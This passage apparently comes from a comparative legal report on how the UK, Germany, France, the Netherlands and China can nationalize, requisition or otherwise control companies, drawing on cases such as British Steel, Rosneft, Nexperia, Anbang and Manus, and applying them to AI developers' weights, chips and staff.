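In May 2026 the government introduced a second bill, which let ministers transfer a steel company's shares or property to the state. According to a summary by the steelworkers' union Community, ministers first had to be satisfied that the transfer served the country's economic resilience, national security or critical infrastructure. The House of Lords added a duty to consider the likely costs and required the valuer to take account of environmental and safety liabilities. It also limited each extension of the powers to two years, according to Westminster Brief's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Bill*. Government and Liberal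 Democrat peers voted against a Conservative amendment that would have limited support to £2.5 billion over three years.

The bill became law on July 15. The government made the regulations transferring British Steel's property the same day, and they came into force on July 16, according to UK Parliament's *British Steel Limited Property Transfer Regulations 2026 Work package* (2026). They needed no vote beforehand, although Parliament could still annul them. The minister Blair McDougall apologized to MPs because the government had laid the regulations before Parliament only after they took effect. In the debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *British Steel* (2026), he said the government had wanted the transfer to happen outside working hours because it was commercially and diplomatically sensitive.

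Jingye knew from the bill that a takeover was likely, but it had almost no time to ask a judge to suspend the regulations. An AI developer in the same position would be worse off, because officials could copy its weights that night. Its best chance would be to go to court before the act passed, but British judges will not stop Parliament from legislating.

McDougall said the government would appoint an independent valuer in the autumn and that compensation "could be nil", because the company had been making losses for some time. Jingye may also claim compensation for the earlier period of state control. In Parallel Parliament's *Jingye Group* (2026), a minister promised an independent assessment of what compensation, "if any", was appropriate for that period.

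Jingye rejects this approach. It calls the government's offer "virtually zero" and says it returned British Steel to profit within a year of buying it, according to *China's Jingye Group demands full compensation from UK over British Steel nationalization* (Global Times, 2026). *Chinese steelmaker Jingye warns UK government may deter more international investment* (Arnoldi, 2026) quotes an August 25 statement in which Jingye again demanded compensation for all its losses.

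By June, Jingye had opened consultations under the investment treaty that Britain and China signed in 1986. The treaty allows arbitration over the amount of compensation if a claim remains unsettled after six months. If the June consultations count as notice of a claim, Jingye could begin arbitration from about December 2026. Arbitrators could order the government to pay more than its valuer recommended, regardless of the act's terms.

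In September 2026 the government also announced plans to acquire Speciality Steel UK, which employs about 1,300 people, after rejecting the preferred private bidder (Young (2026), in *Government plans to nationalise Speciality Steel UK after bid rejected*). The 2025 and 2026 acts apply only to steel, so ministers would need a new act to gain similar powers over an AI developer.

### Powers that need no new act

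The strongest power already available is in the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. It lets the government make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in the UK, or when war or terrorism threatens serious damage to the UK's security. The government can use this power only if the emergency has begun or is about to begin, the regulations are needed urgently, and existing laws would be too slow or might be too weak.

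Emergency regulations can do almost anything that an act of Parliament can. The 2004 act expressly allows them to provide for the requisition or confiscation of property, "with or without compensation". The regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though the government can make new ones. They must be proportionate and compatible with Convention rights, and a court can quash them if they are not.

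An AI system that was disabling hospitals or the electricity grid would probably meet the test, but a wish to join an international project or keep up with China would not. Ministers did not use the power even during the Covid-19 pandemic, preferring to pass a separate act. The time limits would do little to protect model weights.

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers review acquisitions that may threaten national security and block them, undo them or attach conditions. In December 2022 they ordered the investment company LetterOne to sell Upp, a British broadband provider, and the High Court upheld the order in 2024. The act also covers intangible assets, and ministers used it in 2022 to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company.

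These powers apply only to acquisitions, and the act covers only those since November 2020, so ministers could not use it to undo Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind. They might be able to block a new transfer of code or weights out of the British company. They could also order an owner to sell the company, but the act does not let the state take it.

The Patents Act 1977 has secrecy and government-use rules like those in the United States. Officials can forbid the publication of a patent application if publication could harm national security or public safety, and they must review the ban at least once a year. Under the "Crown use" provisions, a government department can use a patented invention for the services of the Crown without the owner's consent, in return for payment. As in the United States, these powers do little to help the government obtain weights and training methods that a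 developer never patented.

### What a UK act could reach at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but it has research teams in the United States and elsewhere, and its parent, Alphabet, is based in California. Parliament could pass an act, modelled on the steel legislation, to transfer DeepMind's British company and its property to the state.

| Asset | If it is in the UK | If it is abroad |
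|---|---|---|
| Shares in DeepMind companies | The state becomes the owner of the British company | Shares in American companies stay with Alphabet |
| Model weights | Officials can copy them if they can decrypt them | Officials need help from someone with access |
| Chips | Officials can take them | Out of reach |
| Patents | The state can take or use British patents | Foreign law governs foreign patents |
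| Staff | They can stay or resign | They keep working for Google |
| Future training | Parliament can ban it | Google can continue |

If the state took the British company's shares, the company would still own whatever it had owned before, including assets abroad. If the state took property instead, ministers could choose the useful assets, but foreign courts might not recognize the transfer. In *Republic of Iraq v. First National City Bank* (1965), a US appeals court refused to give effect to Iraq's confiscation of its former king's property in New York. An American judge would probably be at least as unwilling to help the British government take model weights from a server in the United States.

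Neither method would work if the weights belonged to an American company in the Google group. Google has a data centre in Hertfordshire, north of London, and any model running there must have a copy of its weights in the building while it runs. Officials who arrived without warning might get that copy. But a parliamentary debate would give Google days of notice, and the company could cut off its London office's access to its systems within minutes.

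Parliament could pass a law to try to keep the computers running. The Banking Act 2009 requires companies in a failed bank's former group to keep supplying the services that the transferred business needs, for reasonable payment. A similar duty on Google's British subsidiaries would be enforceable in London, but one on its American companies would be of little use unless Google chose to comply. The US government could also forbid Google to send weights or provide access, as it did with Anthropic's foreign users in June 2026.

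Researchers in London would be the most valuable resource within the UK government's reach. Their contracts could pass to the state, and English courts, unlike California's, have long enforced reasonable non-compete clauses. These clauses might slow departures to a rival, but the state would still have to obtain chips for them to use.

Compensation would also be hard to calculate, because DeepMind's British company has earned its revenue mainly by doing research for other Alphabet companies. A valuer who assumed that Alphabet would stop buying this research could reach a low figure. Alphabet would answer that the purchases had ended only because of the takeover. This distinguishes the case from that of Northern Rock, which already depended on public money before it was nationalized. Britain and the United States have no investment treaty like the one Jingye is using, so Alphabet would have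 to rely on the British courts, the European Court of Human Rights and pressure from the US government.

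## Seizure and nationalization law in Germany, France and the Netherlands

All three countries allow nationalization. Constitutional courts in Germany and France can strike down a nationalization act, whereas British courts must apply one. Dutch judges may not test an act of parliament against the Dutch constitution, but they must disregard one that conflicts with a binding treaty such as the European Convention on Human Rights. French law is the most immediately relevant because Mistral, in Paris, is the only company in the three countries that trains general-purpose models near the frontier. Of the three, the Netherlands has most recently used emergency powers on a technology company.

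### What the German constitution allows

Article 14 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, allows expropriation only for the public good and under a law that sets the type and extent of compensation. A law without compensation rules is void. The amount must fairly balance the interests of the public and the owner, and the Federal Constitutional Court held in 1968 that compensation can be below market value.

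German owners have a better chance than American ones of getting the property itself back. Under *Knick*, an American owner can usually claim only money for an authorized taking. In a 1981 case about a gravel pit, by contrast, the German court held that owners who think an expropriation is unlawful must ask a court to annul it, and cannot let it stand and claim compensation instead.

The German court also examines the purpose of a taking more strictly than the US Supreme Court does. In 1987 it ruled against the expropriation of land at Boxberg for a Daimler-Benz test track, because no statute clearly allowed expropriation to create jobs through a private company. The US Supreme Court accepted a similar purpose in *Kelo*. A German law to take over an AI developer would therefore have to specify what the state needs the company for.

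Article 15 lets lawmakers transfer land, natural resources and "means of production" into public ownership, with compensation. The federal parliament has never used it. Lawyers disagree about whether "means of production" covers only things like factories and machines or any kind of business. A data centre counts under the narrow reading, but model weights and a research team probably count only under the broad one. Article 19 requires laws that restrict basic rights to apply generally, so an act aimed at one named company, as in Britain, would need special justification.

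### Trusteeship over energy companies

Germany's fastest power over whole companies covers only the energy sector. Parliament added it to the Energy Security Act in May 2022, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The government can put a company that runs critical energy infrastructure under a trustee if there is a concrete danger that the company will stop doing its job and impair energy supplies. The trustee exercises the shareholders' votes and can replace managers, while the owner keeps the shares. If trusteeship is not enough, the act allows expropriation with compensation.

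In September 2022 the economics ministry used this power to place two German subsidiaries of Rosneft, the Russian state oil company, under trusteeship. The subsidiaries held about 12% of Germany's refining capacity. Rosneft sued in the Federal Administrative Court and lost in March 2023. The judges accepted the ministry's forecast that banks and business partners would abandon the companies and that fuel supplies would be at risk. They treated the trusteeship as a temporary limit on property rather than an expropriation. They also excused the ministry for not hearing Rosneft first, because there were signs that assets might leave the companies.

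The act limited the trusteeship to six months, but the ministry kept renewing it. By October 2026 it had become open-ended and a Rosneft lawsuit against it was on hold, according to *Rosneft-Klage gegen PCK-Treuhandverwaltung ausgesetzt* (2026), a news report on the federal government's answer to a question about the case. An open-ended trusteeship is harder to defend with the 2023 reasoning, which relied partly on the measure being temporary.

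The government went further with the German subsidiary of Gazprom, the Russian gas company. In November 2022, after months of trusteeship, it cut the subsidiary's share capital to zero and issued new shares to the state. It acquired Uniper, Germany's largest gas importer, by agreement when the company was close to collapse from having to replace undelivered Russian gas at much higher prices. In December 2022 the state injected an initial €8 billion and bought out the main shareholder, the Finnish company Fortum, for about €500 million. The state then held 99% of the shares.

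Parliament could write similar trusteeship rules for AI. The Rosneft ruling suggests that courts would uphold these rules if a developer were about to stop serving hospitals or power grids that depended on it. The ruling would offer much less support for a trusteeship if the government wanted the trustee to give the developer's models to an international project, because the trustee's task is to keep the company doing its existing work.

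### The French nationalizations of 1982

François Mitterrand's government, elected in 1981, set out to nationalize five industrial groups, two financial companies and dozens of banks. The Senate voted 184 to 109 that the bill breached the constitution, in particular the right to property. After the National Assembly overrode the Senate, 174 senators and 123 deputies referred the law to the Constitutional Council, which reviews laws before they take effect (Sénat, 1982).

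The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 81-132 DC du 16 janvier 1982* (1982) accepted nationalization in principle. The Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789, which is still part of French constitutional law, allows the state to take property only for public necessity and in return for just compensation paid in advance. The Council left necessity for Parliament to judge unless Parliament had made an obvious error, and it found no such error in a nationalization plan meant to fight unemployment and the economic crisis.

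However, the Council rejected the compensation formula. For listed companies, the formula gave half the weight to the average share price from 1978 to 1980, a quarter to net assets per share, and a quarter to ten times average annual profit per share. If a share had averaged 100 francs, with net assets of 160 francs and annual profit of 8 francs, its owner would receive 50 + 40 + 20, or 110 francs. But the formula ignored assets and profits held in subsidiaries, so if 40 francs of the assets belonged to a subsidiary, the owner would receive only 100 francs. The Council also objected that the formula allowed too little for inflation and deprived shareholders of their 1981 dividends.

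Parliament passed the law again in February 1982, less than a month later. The new compensation formula used share prices from October 1980 to March 1981 and added 14%, which raised the total cost by about a quarter. The state paid in bonds over 15 years. The Council accepted the bonds as payment in advance because the owners could sell them immediately.

The Council had also struck out clauses that let the companies' boards sell foreign subsidiaries. The government proposed to allow such sales by decree, but the committee examining the new bill preferred to delete the clauses, according to the Assemblée nationale's *2e séance du 26 janvier 1982* (1982). The state had already lost Paribas's Swiss subsidiary while the first bill was going through Parliament, when the Swiss investment company Pargesa gained control of it with the help of managers at Paribas.

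### Requisition, and what France could take from Mistral

France can also requisition property under its Defence Code, which Parliament revised in 2023. The cabinet can authorize the requisition of people, companies, goods and services by decree if a current or foreseeable threat endangers the population, the country's territory or activities essential to the life of the nation, or triggers France's international defence commitments. Owners receive compensation for their direct material losses, but this compensation is usually less than the profit they could have made.

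France's power to requisition people is unusual. The US Defense Production Act excludes employment contracts, but a French government facing a serious cyberattack could order Mistral's engineers to keep working. The engineers would probably maintain an existing system, but officials would find it hard to tell whether they were doing their best research. The company could ask an administrative judge to suspend the decree, and the judge should rule within 48 hours in cases involving fundamental freedoms. A judge would probably uphold a requisition during an attack and reject one meant only to strengthen France's position in negotiations over an international project.

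Parliament would have to pass a nationalization act to take permanent control of Mistral. The state could afford the price, since investors valued the company at €11.7 billion in September 2025, far below the valuations of the leading American developers. The 1982 decision suggests that Parliament could pay a recent market price plus an adjustment, but could not base the price on old accounts that leave out Mistral's growth.

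Mistral has published the weights of many of its models, including Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, so the French state would gain little from seizing them. A takeover would be worthwhile mainly for the company's staff, unreleased models and computers. The state could take shares and computers in France, but would need help from other governments to control staff and computers abroad.

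### The Dutch order against Nexperia

Nexperia, a Nijmegen company owned by China's Wingtech since 2019, makes simple chips that cars and household electronics need in large numbers. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economic affairs minister, Vincent Karremans, used the Goods Availability Act of 1952 for the first time, applying it to Nexperia. He had received reports that the company's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was improperly moving money, technology and production capacity to a foreign company that Zhang controlled.

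Staatsblad's *Wet van 10 Juli 1952* (1952), the act as originally passed, defined "goods" to include intangible things. A minister could forbid an owner to move, alter or use up goods without permission, or could order specified changes. The minister could also require the owner to comply outside the Netherlands. The state had to compensate owners for any loss. The act did not provide for transferring ownership.

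The order barred Nexperia from changing its assets, intellectual property, operations or personnel for a year, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff. Yicai's *Wingtech Hasn't Fully Regained Control of Nexperia Despite Dutch Gov't Lifting Order* reported that it applied to the company and 30 subsidiaries, branches and offices worldwide. Karremans could block or reverse harmful decisions, but ordinary production could continue. In the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), a letter to parliament, he insisted that the state was acting only as a supervisor and was not taking over the company.

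On October 1, several Nexperia directors asked the Enterprise Chamber, a company court in Amsterdam, for an inquiry into mismanagement. Within a week, the court suspended Zhang, appointed a temporary director with the deciding vote, and placed all but one of the shares under an administrator. The Dutch government stressed in its *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) that these measures were legally separate from the minister's order, but the state joined the case and supported the directors.

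The minister wanted to secure Europe's supply of chips, whereas the court has to act in the interest of the company. The court could intervene, much as it did at Nexperia, if an AI developer's chief executive were secretly moving model weights to a private company. But it would have little basis for making a well-run developer give its weights to an international project.

### Why control of the head office was not enough

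Nexperia makes most of its silicon wafers in Germany and the United Kingdom. It ships them to plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines, which cut them into chips, then package and test the chips. On October 4, 2025, China required licences for deliveries from Nexperia's Chinese sites. The resulting shortages made some customers stop production.

The head office also lost the cooperation of its Chinese subsidiary. On October 18 the subsidiary told its staff to ignore instructions from the Netherlands, according to Caixin Global's *Wingtech's Nexperia China Unit Tells Staff to Ignore Dutch Parent* (2025). *Nexperia calls on Chinese units to help rebuild disrupted supply chain* (Vimal, 2025) reports that by late November the head office had tried repeatedly to restore contact but had received no response.

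The weakness of the Nexperia order was that it worked through the head office's control of its subsidiaries, so it depended on cooperation from management. Karremans explained this in *Beantwoording vragen over de situatie omtrent de ingreep bij Nexperia* (Karremans 2025), his answers to questions from parliament. The head office still legally owned the Chinese companies, but it needed local managers to follow its instructions and Chinese authorities to enforce its rights if those managers refused.

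Karremans suspended the order on November 19, after China began to allow exports again. Nexperia still had to tell him about transfers of equipment and knowledge between its sites. The court's measures stayed in force, so Wingtech did not regain control of the company. In February 2026 the court ordered a full investigation and upheld Zhang's suspension (Reuters, *Dutch court orders investigation into Nexperia*, 2026).

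The dispute then spread to Chinese courts. In August, a court in Dongguan froze about 2.14 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and a related company, along with Nexperia's stakes in its Chinese subsidiaries, according to Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026). Wingtech is seeking 8 billion yuan in damages from Nexperia (Zhang (2026), *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia*). Nexperia is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and others, alleging that they built a rival supply chain (Li (2026), *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*).

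On November 11, 2026, the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to stop interfering and to withdraw two of its claims in Dongguan. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that fines could reach €300 million. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China. The court-appointed officials may now look for new investors, but they acknowledge Wingtech controls the Chinese subsidiaries in practice.

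A European government that took over an AI developer would still need American chips and perhaps American cloud services, and the US government could restrict both. Staff in a foreign office might also hold copies of the model's weights. An order to the head office could forbid them to use those copies, but a foreign court might refuse to enforce it.

### What European Union law adds

Article 345 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets each member state decide its own system of property ownership. A member state may therefore nationalize a company, but it still has to follow the rest of EU law. In *Essent* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice held that Article 345 did not exempt a Dutch ban on privatizing energy networks from the rules on free movement of capital, so the Netherlands had to justify the ban.

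Free movement of capital also protects investors from outside the EU. Governments can restrict it for public security, but only against a genuine and sufficiently serious threat. A state takeover of Mistral during a major attack would meet that test more easily than a takeover meant to improve French industry.

EU rules on the free movement of capital limit member states' use of golden shares like the one the US government holds in U.S. Steel. In 2002 the European Court of Justice ruled against a French golden share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine because the minister could refuse large share purchases and block asset sales without precise criteria. On the same day it upheld Belgian golden shares in two energy companies because the minister could oppose only specified decisions, within a deadline and for reasons that a court could review. A French veto over moving Mistral's weights abroad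 would have a good chance of being upheld if the law defined the threat and set a deadline, but a general veto over Mistral's strategy would probably fail.

Under EU state aid rules, a government generally needs the European Commission's approval before it pays the owners more than the market price or funds a nationalized developer on terms no private investor would accept. The Commission approved up to €34.5 billion for Uniper on condition that Germany reduce its stake to no more than 25% plus one share by the end of 2028. A non-commercial research laboratory might avoid these rules, because they cover only economic activity. That would favour a project modelled on CERN over one that sold access to its models.

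The EU itself has no general power to seize an AI developer. It owns nuclear material through Euratom, but not chips or model weights. Under the Chips Act of 2023, the Commission can make certain chip factories prioritize crisis orders, but this power does not cover AI developers.

### Fast powers and strong ones

The table ranks the instruments by speed, with the fastest first, and grades their reach and their strength in court.

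| Instrument | Speed | Reach over an AI developer | Strength in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch availability order | Same day | Medium: can freeze assets but not transfer them | Uncertain: used only once |
| German trusteeship | Same day | None: covers only energy companies | Strong within the energy sector |
| French requisition | Days | Medium: property, services and staff during a threat | Fair in an emergency, otherwise weak |
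| Dutch company-court measures | Days | Limited: management and shareholder votes | Strong if there is evidence of mismanagement |
| Negotiated purchase, as with Uniper | About three months | High: the whole company, with the seller's help abroad | Very strong |
| French nationalization act | About five months | High at home, weaker abroad | Strong once the Constitutional Council approves |
| New German nationalization law | Months or longer | High at home if Article 15 covers AI | Uncertain: Article 15 is unused |

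A negotiated purchase can cover the most assets and is the least open to legal challenge, because the owner can hand over foreign subsidiaries and has no reason to sue. The powers that governments can use quickly are better at keeping assets in place than at transferring them. A Dutch minister could therefore bar a developer from moving its model weights and computers on the first day, while parliament debated a law to acquire them.

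France could do something similar with a requisition, but only during a genuine threat. Without such a threat, Mistral would have months of warning while Parliament debated a nationalization bill. It could use that time to move unreleased models and willing staff abroad, much as Paribas's managers helped move control of their Swiss bank.

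## How the Chinese state can direct and take over technology firms

China has the leading AI developers outside the United States, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, so a joint project between the two countries would depend on what the Chinese government can get from them. The government has broad legal powers over companies, and courts do little to limit those powers. In the best-known cases, though, officials relied on licences, criminal charges and travel bans rather than formal expropriation.

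### Property and compensation

Article 13 of the Constitution protects citizens' lawful private property but lets the state expropriate or requisition it in the public interest, under a law and with compensation. *大陸國防動員法16年來首次大修* (2026), a Taiwanese news report from 蕃新聞, explains that expropriation, unlike requisition, transfers ownership.

The Constitution does not set how much the state must pay for property it takes, but Article 117 of the Civil Code requires "fair and reasonable" compensation. When the state takes property for defence mobilization, Article 51 of the National Defence Law requires such compensation only for "direct economic losses", according to China Daily's *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020). That wording could exclude expected future profits, which make up much of an AI developer's value.

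Under Article 11 of the Legislation Law, only a statute can authorize the state to expropriate or requisition property it does not own, so a ministry cannot create such a power by itself. China has detailed procedures for expropriating land and buildings, but no general statute for taking a private company's shares or model weights in peacetime. The government could fill that gap quickly, because the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which passes most statutes, meets about every two months and does not reject bills that the Communist Party leadership supports.

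### The mobilization law of October 2026

The National Defence Mobilization Law contains the strongest formal power. The Standing Committee revised the law on August 28, 2026, for the first time since 2010, and the new version took effect on October 1 (China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026)).

Article 13 of the revised National Defense Mobilization Law, effective 1 October 2026, lets the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress order national or partial mobilization when a threat arises to China's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity, security or "development interests". If the threat is direct and needs an immediate response, Article 14 lets the State Council (the cabinet) and the Central Military Commission act before the Standing Committee decides, while reporting to it at the same time. 党建网's *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行*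 (2026) gives the official text of both articles. Article 9 of the 2010 law, translated in Lexis China's *National Defense Mobilization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2010), already contained the emergency route. The addition of development interests matters more, because officials could argue that falling behind in AI threatens them.

Once the state has ordered mobilization, Chapter 10 of the National Defence Mobilization Law lets local governments take civilian property if official reserves run short. Article 61 of the April draft (NPC Observer, *中华人民共和国国防动员法(修订草案)*, 2026) defined this property as facilities, equipment, premises and other materials that organizations or individuals "own or use". That definition would cover a data centre even if the developer only rented it, a case the American plant-seizure statutes cover poorly. Under the draft's Article 65, the government would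 return the property after use and pay for direct losses. 紫牛新闻's *国防动员人人有责 南京市鼓楼区开展专题解读* (2026) reports that officials in Nanjing described the final law in similar terms in November.

The draft revision of the mobilization law covered only requisition, and the final version added expropriation. That power is new to the mobilization law, but the National Defence Law already let the state expropriate property for mobilization, so the revision mostly makes the two laws consistent. Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis* instead presents the addition as a grant of greater power over private property.

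Article 49 applies more easily to model weights than a list of facilities, equipment and materials does. During mobilization, it requires companies that supply "technology, data, software" to military research and production to give that work priority. An official could demand a model under this article, but the developer might argue, as an American company facing a rated order might, that priority service does not require handing over a copy of the weights.

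The mobilization law also covers people. The April draft made men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 liable for defence service, with no age limit for specialists whose skills the state needed. Defence service means supporting military operations, dealing with war damage or helping to keep public order. It could therefore include running AI systems for the army, but would not obviously include research for a civilian project.

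Companies have some duties under China's revised National Defense Mobilization Law even before any mobilization. Article 26 requires companies to report their resources accurately when officials survey them, and Article 47 requires companies with military production tasks to keep reserves of technology, data and software. In *专家解读新修订的国防动员法* (佟, 2026), an interview in a military newspaper, law professor Li Weihai said that the law extends mobilization to data and the allocation of computing power.

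Hoffman's *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization* concludes that the law treats models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 as assets the state can mobilize. That is a fair description of the law in wartime. In peacetime, the law gives officials information and requires some preparation, but does not let them take a developer's property.

### Duties to assist, and controls on exports

Other laws apply without a mobilization order. The table gives the provisions most relevant to an AI developer.

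| Law | Provision | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Law | Articles 7 and 14 | Intelligence agencies can require organizations and citizens to assist them |
| National Intelligence Law | Article 17 | Agencies can requisition vehicles, communications equipment and buildings, with compensation |
| Cybersecurity Law of 2016 | Article 28 | Police and state security can require technical support from network operators |
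| Data Security Law | Article 35 | Police and state security can obtain data for national security or criminal investigations |
| Export Control Law | Article 2 | The state can control transfers of technology and related data to foreigners |

The duty to assist intelligence work is the broadest because the law does not define "assist". An intelligence agency could ask DeepSeek for a copy of an unreleased model, and the company would have no obvious legal ground to refuse. But the request would have to serve intelligence work. If the government wanted to run the model as a public service or share it with other countries, it would need another legal basis or the company's agreement.

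Export controls let the Chinese state stop a company from sending technology abroad, but they don't give the state a copy. China keeps a catalogue of technologies that need an export licence. In August 2020, while the Trump administration was trying to force ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China's commerce ministry added personalized recommendation technology to the catalogue. ByteDance then needed Beijing's permission to include TikTok's algorithm in a sale.

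### Golden shares, Party committees and regulators

The Chinese state has also acquired golden shares in technology companies. In April 2021 a state-backed company bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors. State investors took similar stakes in a Weibo subsidiary in 2020 and an Alibaba media unit in Guangzhou in 2023. These stakes mainly give the state influence over news and video. The Alibaba stake does not extend to the group's cloud business or to Qwen, its family of AI models.

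The Communist Party's constitution requires a branch in any organization with at least three Party members, and Article 18 of the Company Law requires companies to provide the conditions for Party activities. In a state-owned company, the Party committee discusses major business decisions before the board makes them. A private company's committee has no legal right to do this, so its influence depends on who its members are and how much weight managers give its views.

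Regulators have more immediate leverage because technology companies need their approval to operate. Since August 2023, developers have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering many generative AI services to the public. Those rules exempt models that a company keeps for internal research, so regulators can use them to delay a release but not to stop a training run.

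The campaign that began in late 2020 showed how much regulators could do to companies without taking ownership of them. The competition authority fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan in April 2021, equal to 4% of its domestic sales in 2019. In July 2021 the government ordered companies that taught school subjects to become non-profit. The order destroyed most of the value of a large private industry, and the government paid no compensation. If China promised an international project that its companies would stop training frontier models, officials could probably stop them in the same way.

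### Travel limits on AI researchers

The state has also made it harder for AI researchers to leave China. In early 2025, American news outlets reported that officials had advised leading researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and that DeepSeek's parent company had collected some employees' passports.

These limits became stricter in 2026. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), summarizing Bloomberg's reporting, describes travel restrictions since the start of the year on top AI staff at private companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek. By late September, the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission, even for short trips abroad. The evidence comes from unnamed sources, and nobody has published a list of the people affected.

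Some exit bans now also have a public legal basis. Rules that took effect on September 15 let officials bar citizens from leaving if they endanger "industrial or technological security" or violate technology export rules, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). The political scientist Chong Ja Ian told the news agency AFP that officials can easily adjust such vague categories. A researcher who wanted to join a foreign laboratory could therefore struggle to know in advance whether the move was legal.

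Travel limits address the problem of departing staff that Hallard described for American developers. Chinese researchers can still resign, but they cannot easily take their know-how abroad. The limits do not make researchers do good work, and they give ambitious students a reason to leave the country before they are important enough to need permission.

### Anbang: a takeover through the insurance regulator

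Anbang was a private insurer that grew quickly by selling short-term investment products and used the money to buy foreign assets, including the Waldorf Astoria hotel in New York. On February 23, 2018, the insurance regulator took over Anbang under Article 144 of the Insurance Law, which allows a takeover if an insurer breaks the law in a way that seriously threatens its ability to pay its debts.

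A government working group replaced Anbang's board and shareholders' meeting. On the same day, prosecutors announced charges against the company's chairman, Wu Xiaohui. In May a Shanghai court sentenced him to 18 years in prison for fraud and embezzlement and ordered the confiscation of 10.5 billion yuan of his property.

The regulator also cancelled its approval of earlier capital increases after finding that shareholders had used false documents to support them. In April 2018 a state-run insurance rescue fund put 60.8 billion yuan into the company and received about 98% of the shares. The government acquired the company without expropriating it, and could argue that it owed the former owners nothing because they had never properly paid for their shares.

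The takeover ended in February 2020, at the Insurance Law's two-year limit. By then Anbang had paid out 1.5 trillion yuan on its short-term products, and a new state-controlled company, Dajia, had taken over its main businesses. Unlike the Dutch minister at Nexperia, the Chinese government kept effective control of important foreign assets, because the managers of Anbang's foreign subsidiaries continued to follow its instructions.

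The Anbang case shows that the Chinese government can remove the owners of a very large private company within weeks. It is weaker evidence about AI developers, because no law gives a regulator similar power to take them over and because the government had a strong financial reason to intervene at Anbang, much as Britain did at Northern Rock. Officials could charge an AI executive with fraud, but they would need some other way to obtain the company's shares.

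### Ant: control through restructuring

Ant Group, the payments company that Jack Ma founded as an offshoot of Alibaba, was about to sell shares worth more than $34 billion in November 2020. In late October Ma publicly criticized financial regulators. They summoned him on November 2, and the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the sale the next day, two days before trading was due to start.

Over the next two and a half years, regulators made Ant reorganize its lending business and apply to become a financial holding company, which would put the whole group under the central bank's supervision. A company owned by the city of Hangzhou bought 10% of Ant's consumer-lending unit, and a Zhejiang provincial company took a stake equal to Ant's own in a new credit-scoring venture. In January 2023 Ma gave up control, and his share of the votes fell from more than 50% to about 6%. Regulators fined Ant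 about 7.1 billion yuan that July. Ant then offered to buy back some of its shares at a valuation of about $79 billion, roughly a quarter of its value before the cancelled sale.

Regulators got the control they wanted over how much Ant could lend and who held its data on borrowers without taking the company into public ownership, and most of its shareholders stayed. They could do this because Ant needed financial licences. An AI developer also needs official approval to run a public chatbot, but to control one that did only research, regulators would have to put pressure on its computing supply, funding or staff.

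### Manus: undoing a foreign purchase

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that can browse the web and write reports by itself. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, began in China in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. After raising $75 million in a round led by the American investor Benchmark, it closed those offices, laid off staff and moved to Singapore (China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026)). Meta bought it on December 29, 2025, for more than $2 billion.

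In January 2026 the Chinese commerce ministry said it would examine whether the purchase of Manus complied with rules on technology exports and overseas investment. In March, officials reportedly barred two of Manus's founders from leaving China. In April the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency that also handles security reviews of foreign investment, prohibited the purchase and told the companies to undo it.

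Meta complied even though it had already completed the deal. In June it cut Manus off from its data systems, while Manus's founders tried to raise $1 billion to buy the company back, according to Stan's *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (2026). On August 11 Manus told users that it was becoming independent again and would delete some of the data they had created since the purchase (ChinaTechNews, *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal*, 2026). *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (China Money Network, 2026) reports that Manus's ownership was still unsettled in September, with the Chinese company Tencent discussed as a possible largest shareholder.

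Moving Manus's registration to Singapore did not protect its deal with Meta, because the founders and some of the technology still had links to China. Travel bans on two people may have given Beijing more leverage than any claim over the Singapore company. The order separated Manus from Meta, but it did not give the Chinese state the company, and it could not undo what Meta's engineers had learned in five months. China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) calls the result a "rare unwinding", so it is too early to treat it as normal practice.

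### What a company could contest

Chinese companies can sue government bodies under the Administrative Litigation Law, and Article 12 expressly covers disputes over expropriation, requisition and compensation. Article 13 excludes rules of general application, internal personnel decisions, decisions that a statute makes final, and acts of state in fields such as defence and foreign affairs.

An AI developer could therefore not challenge an order to mobilize, but it could in principle challenge a local government's decision to requisition its data centre during the mobilization, or the compensation it received. A decision to join an international AI project would probably also count as an act of state, although a separate order taking one company's property might not.

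Courts cannot review decisions made under several of the state's most useful powers. Article 35 of the Foreign Investment Law makes security-review decisions final, which would have blocked a lawsuit over the Manus order. Article 24 of the Data Security Law does the same for data security reviews. Under Article 41 of the Export Control Law, a company that fails to get a licence can ask for an administrative review, but the result is final.

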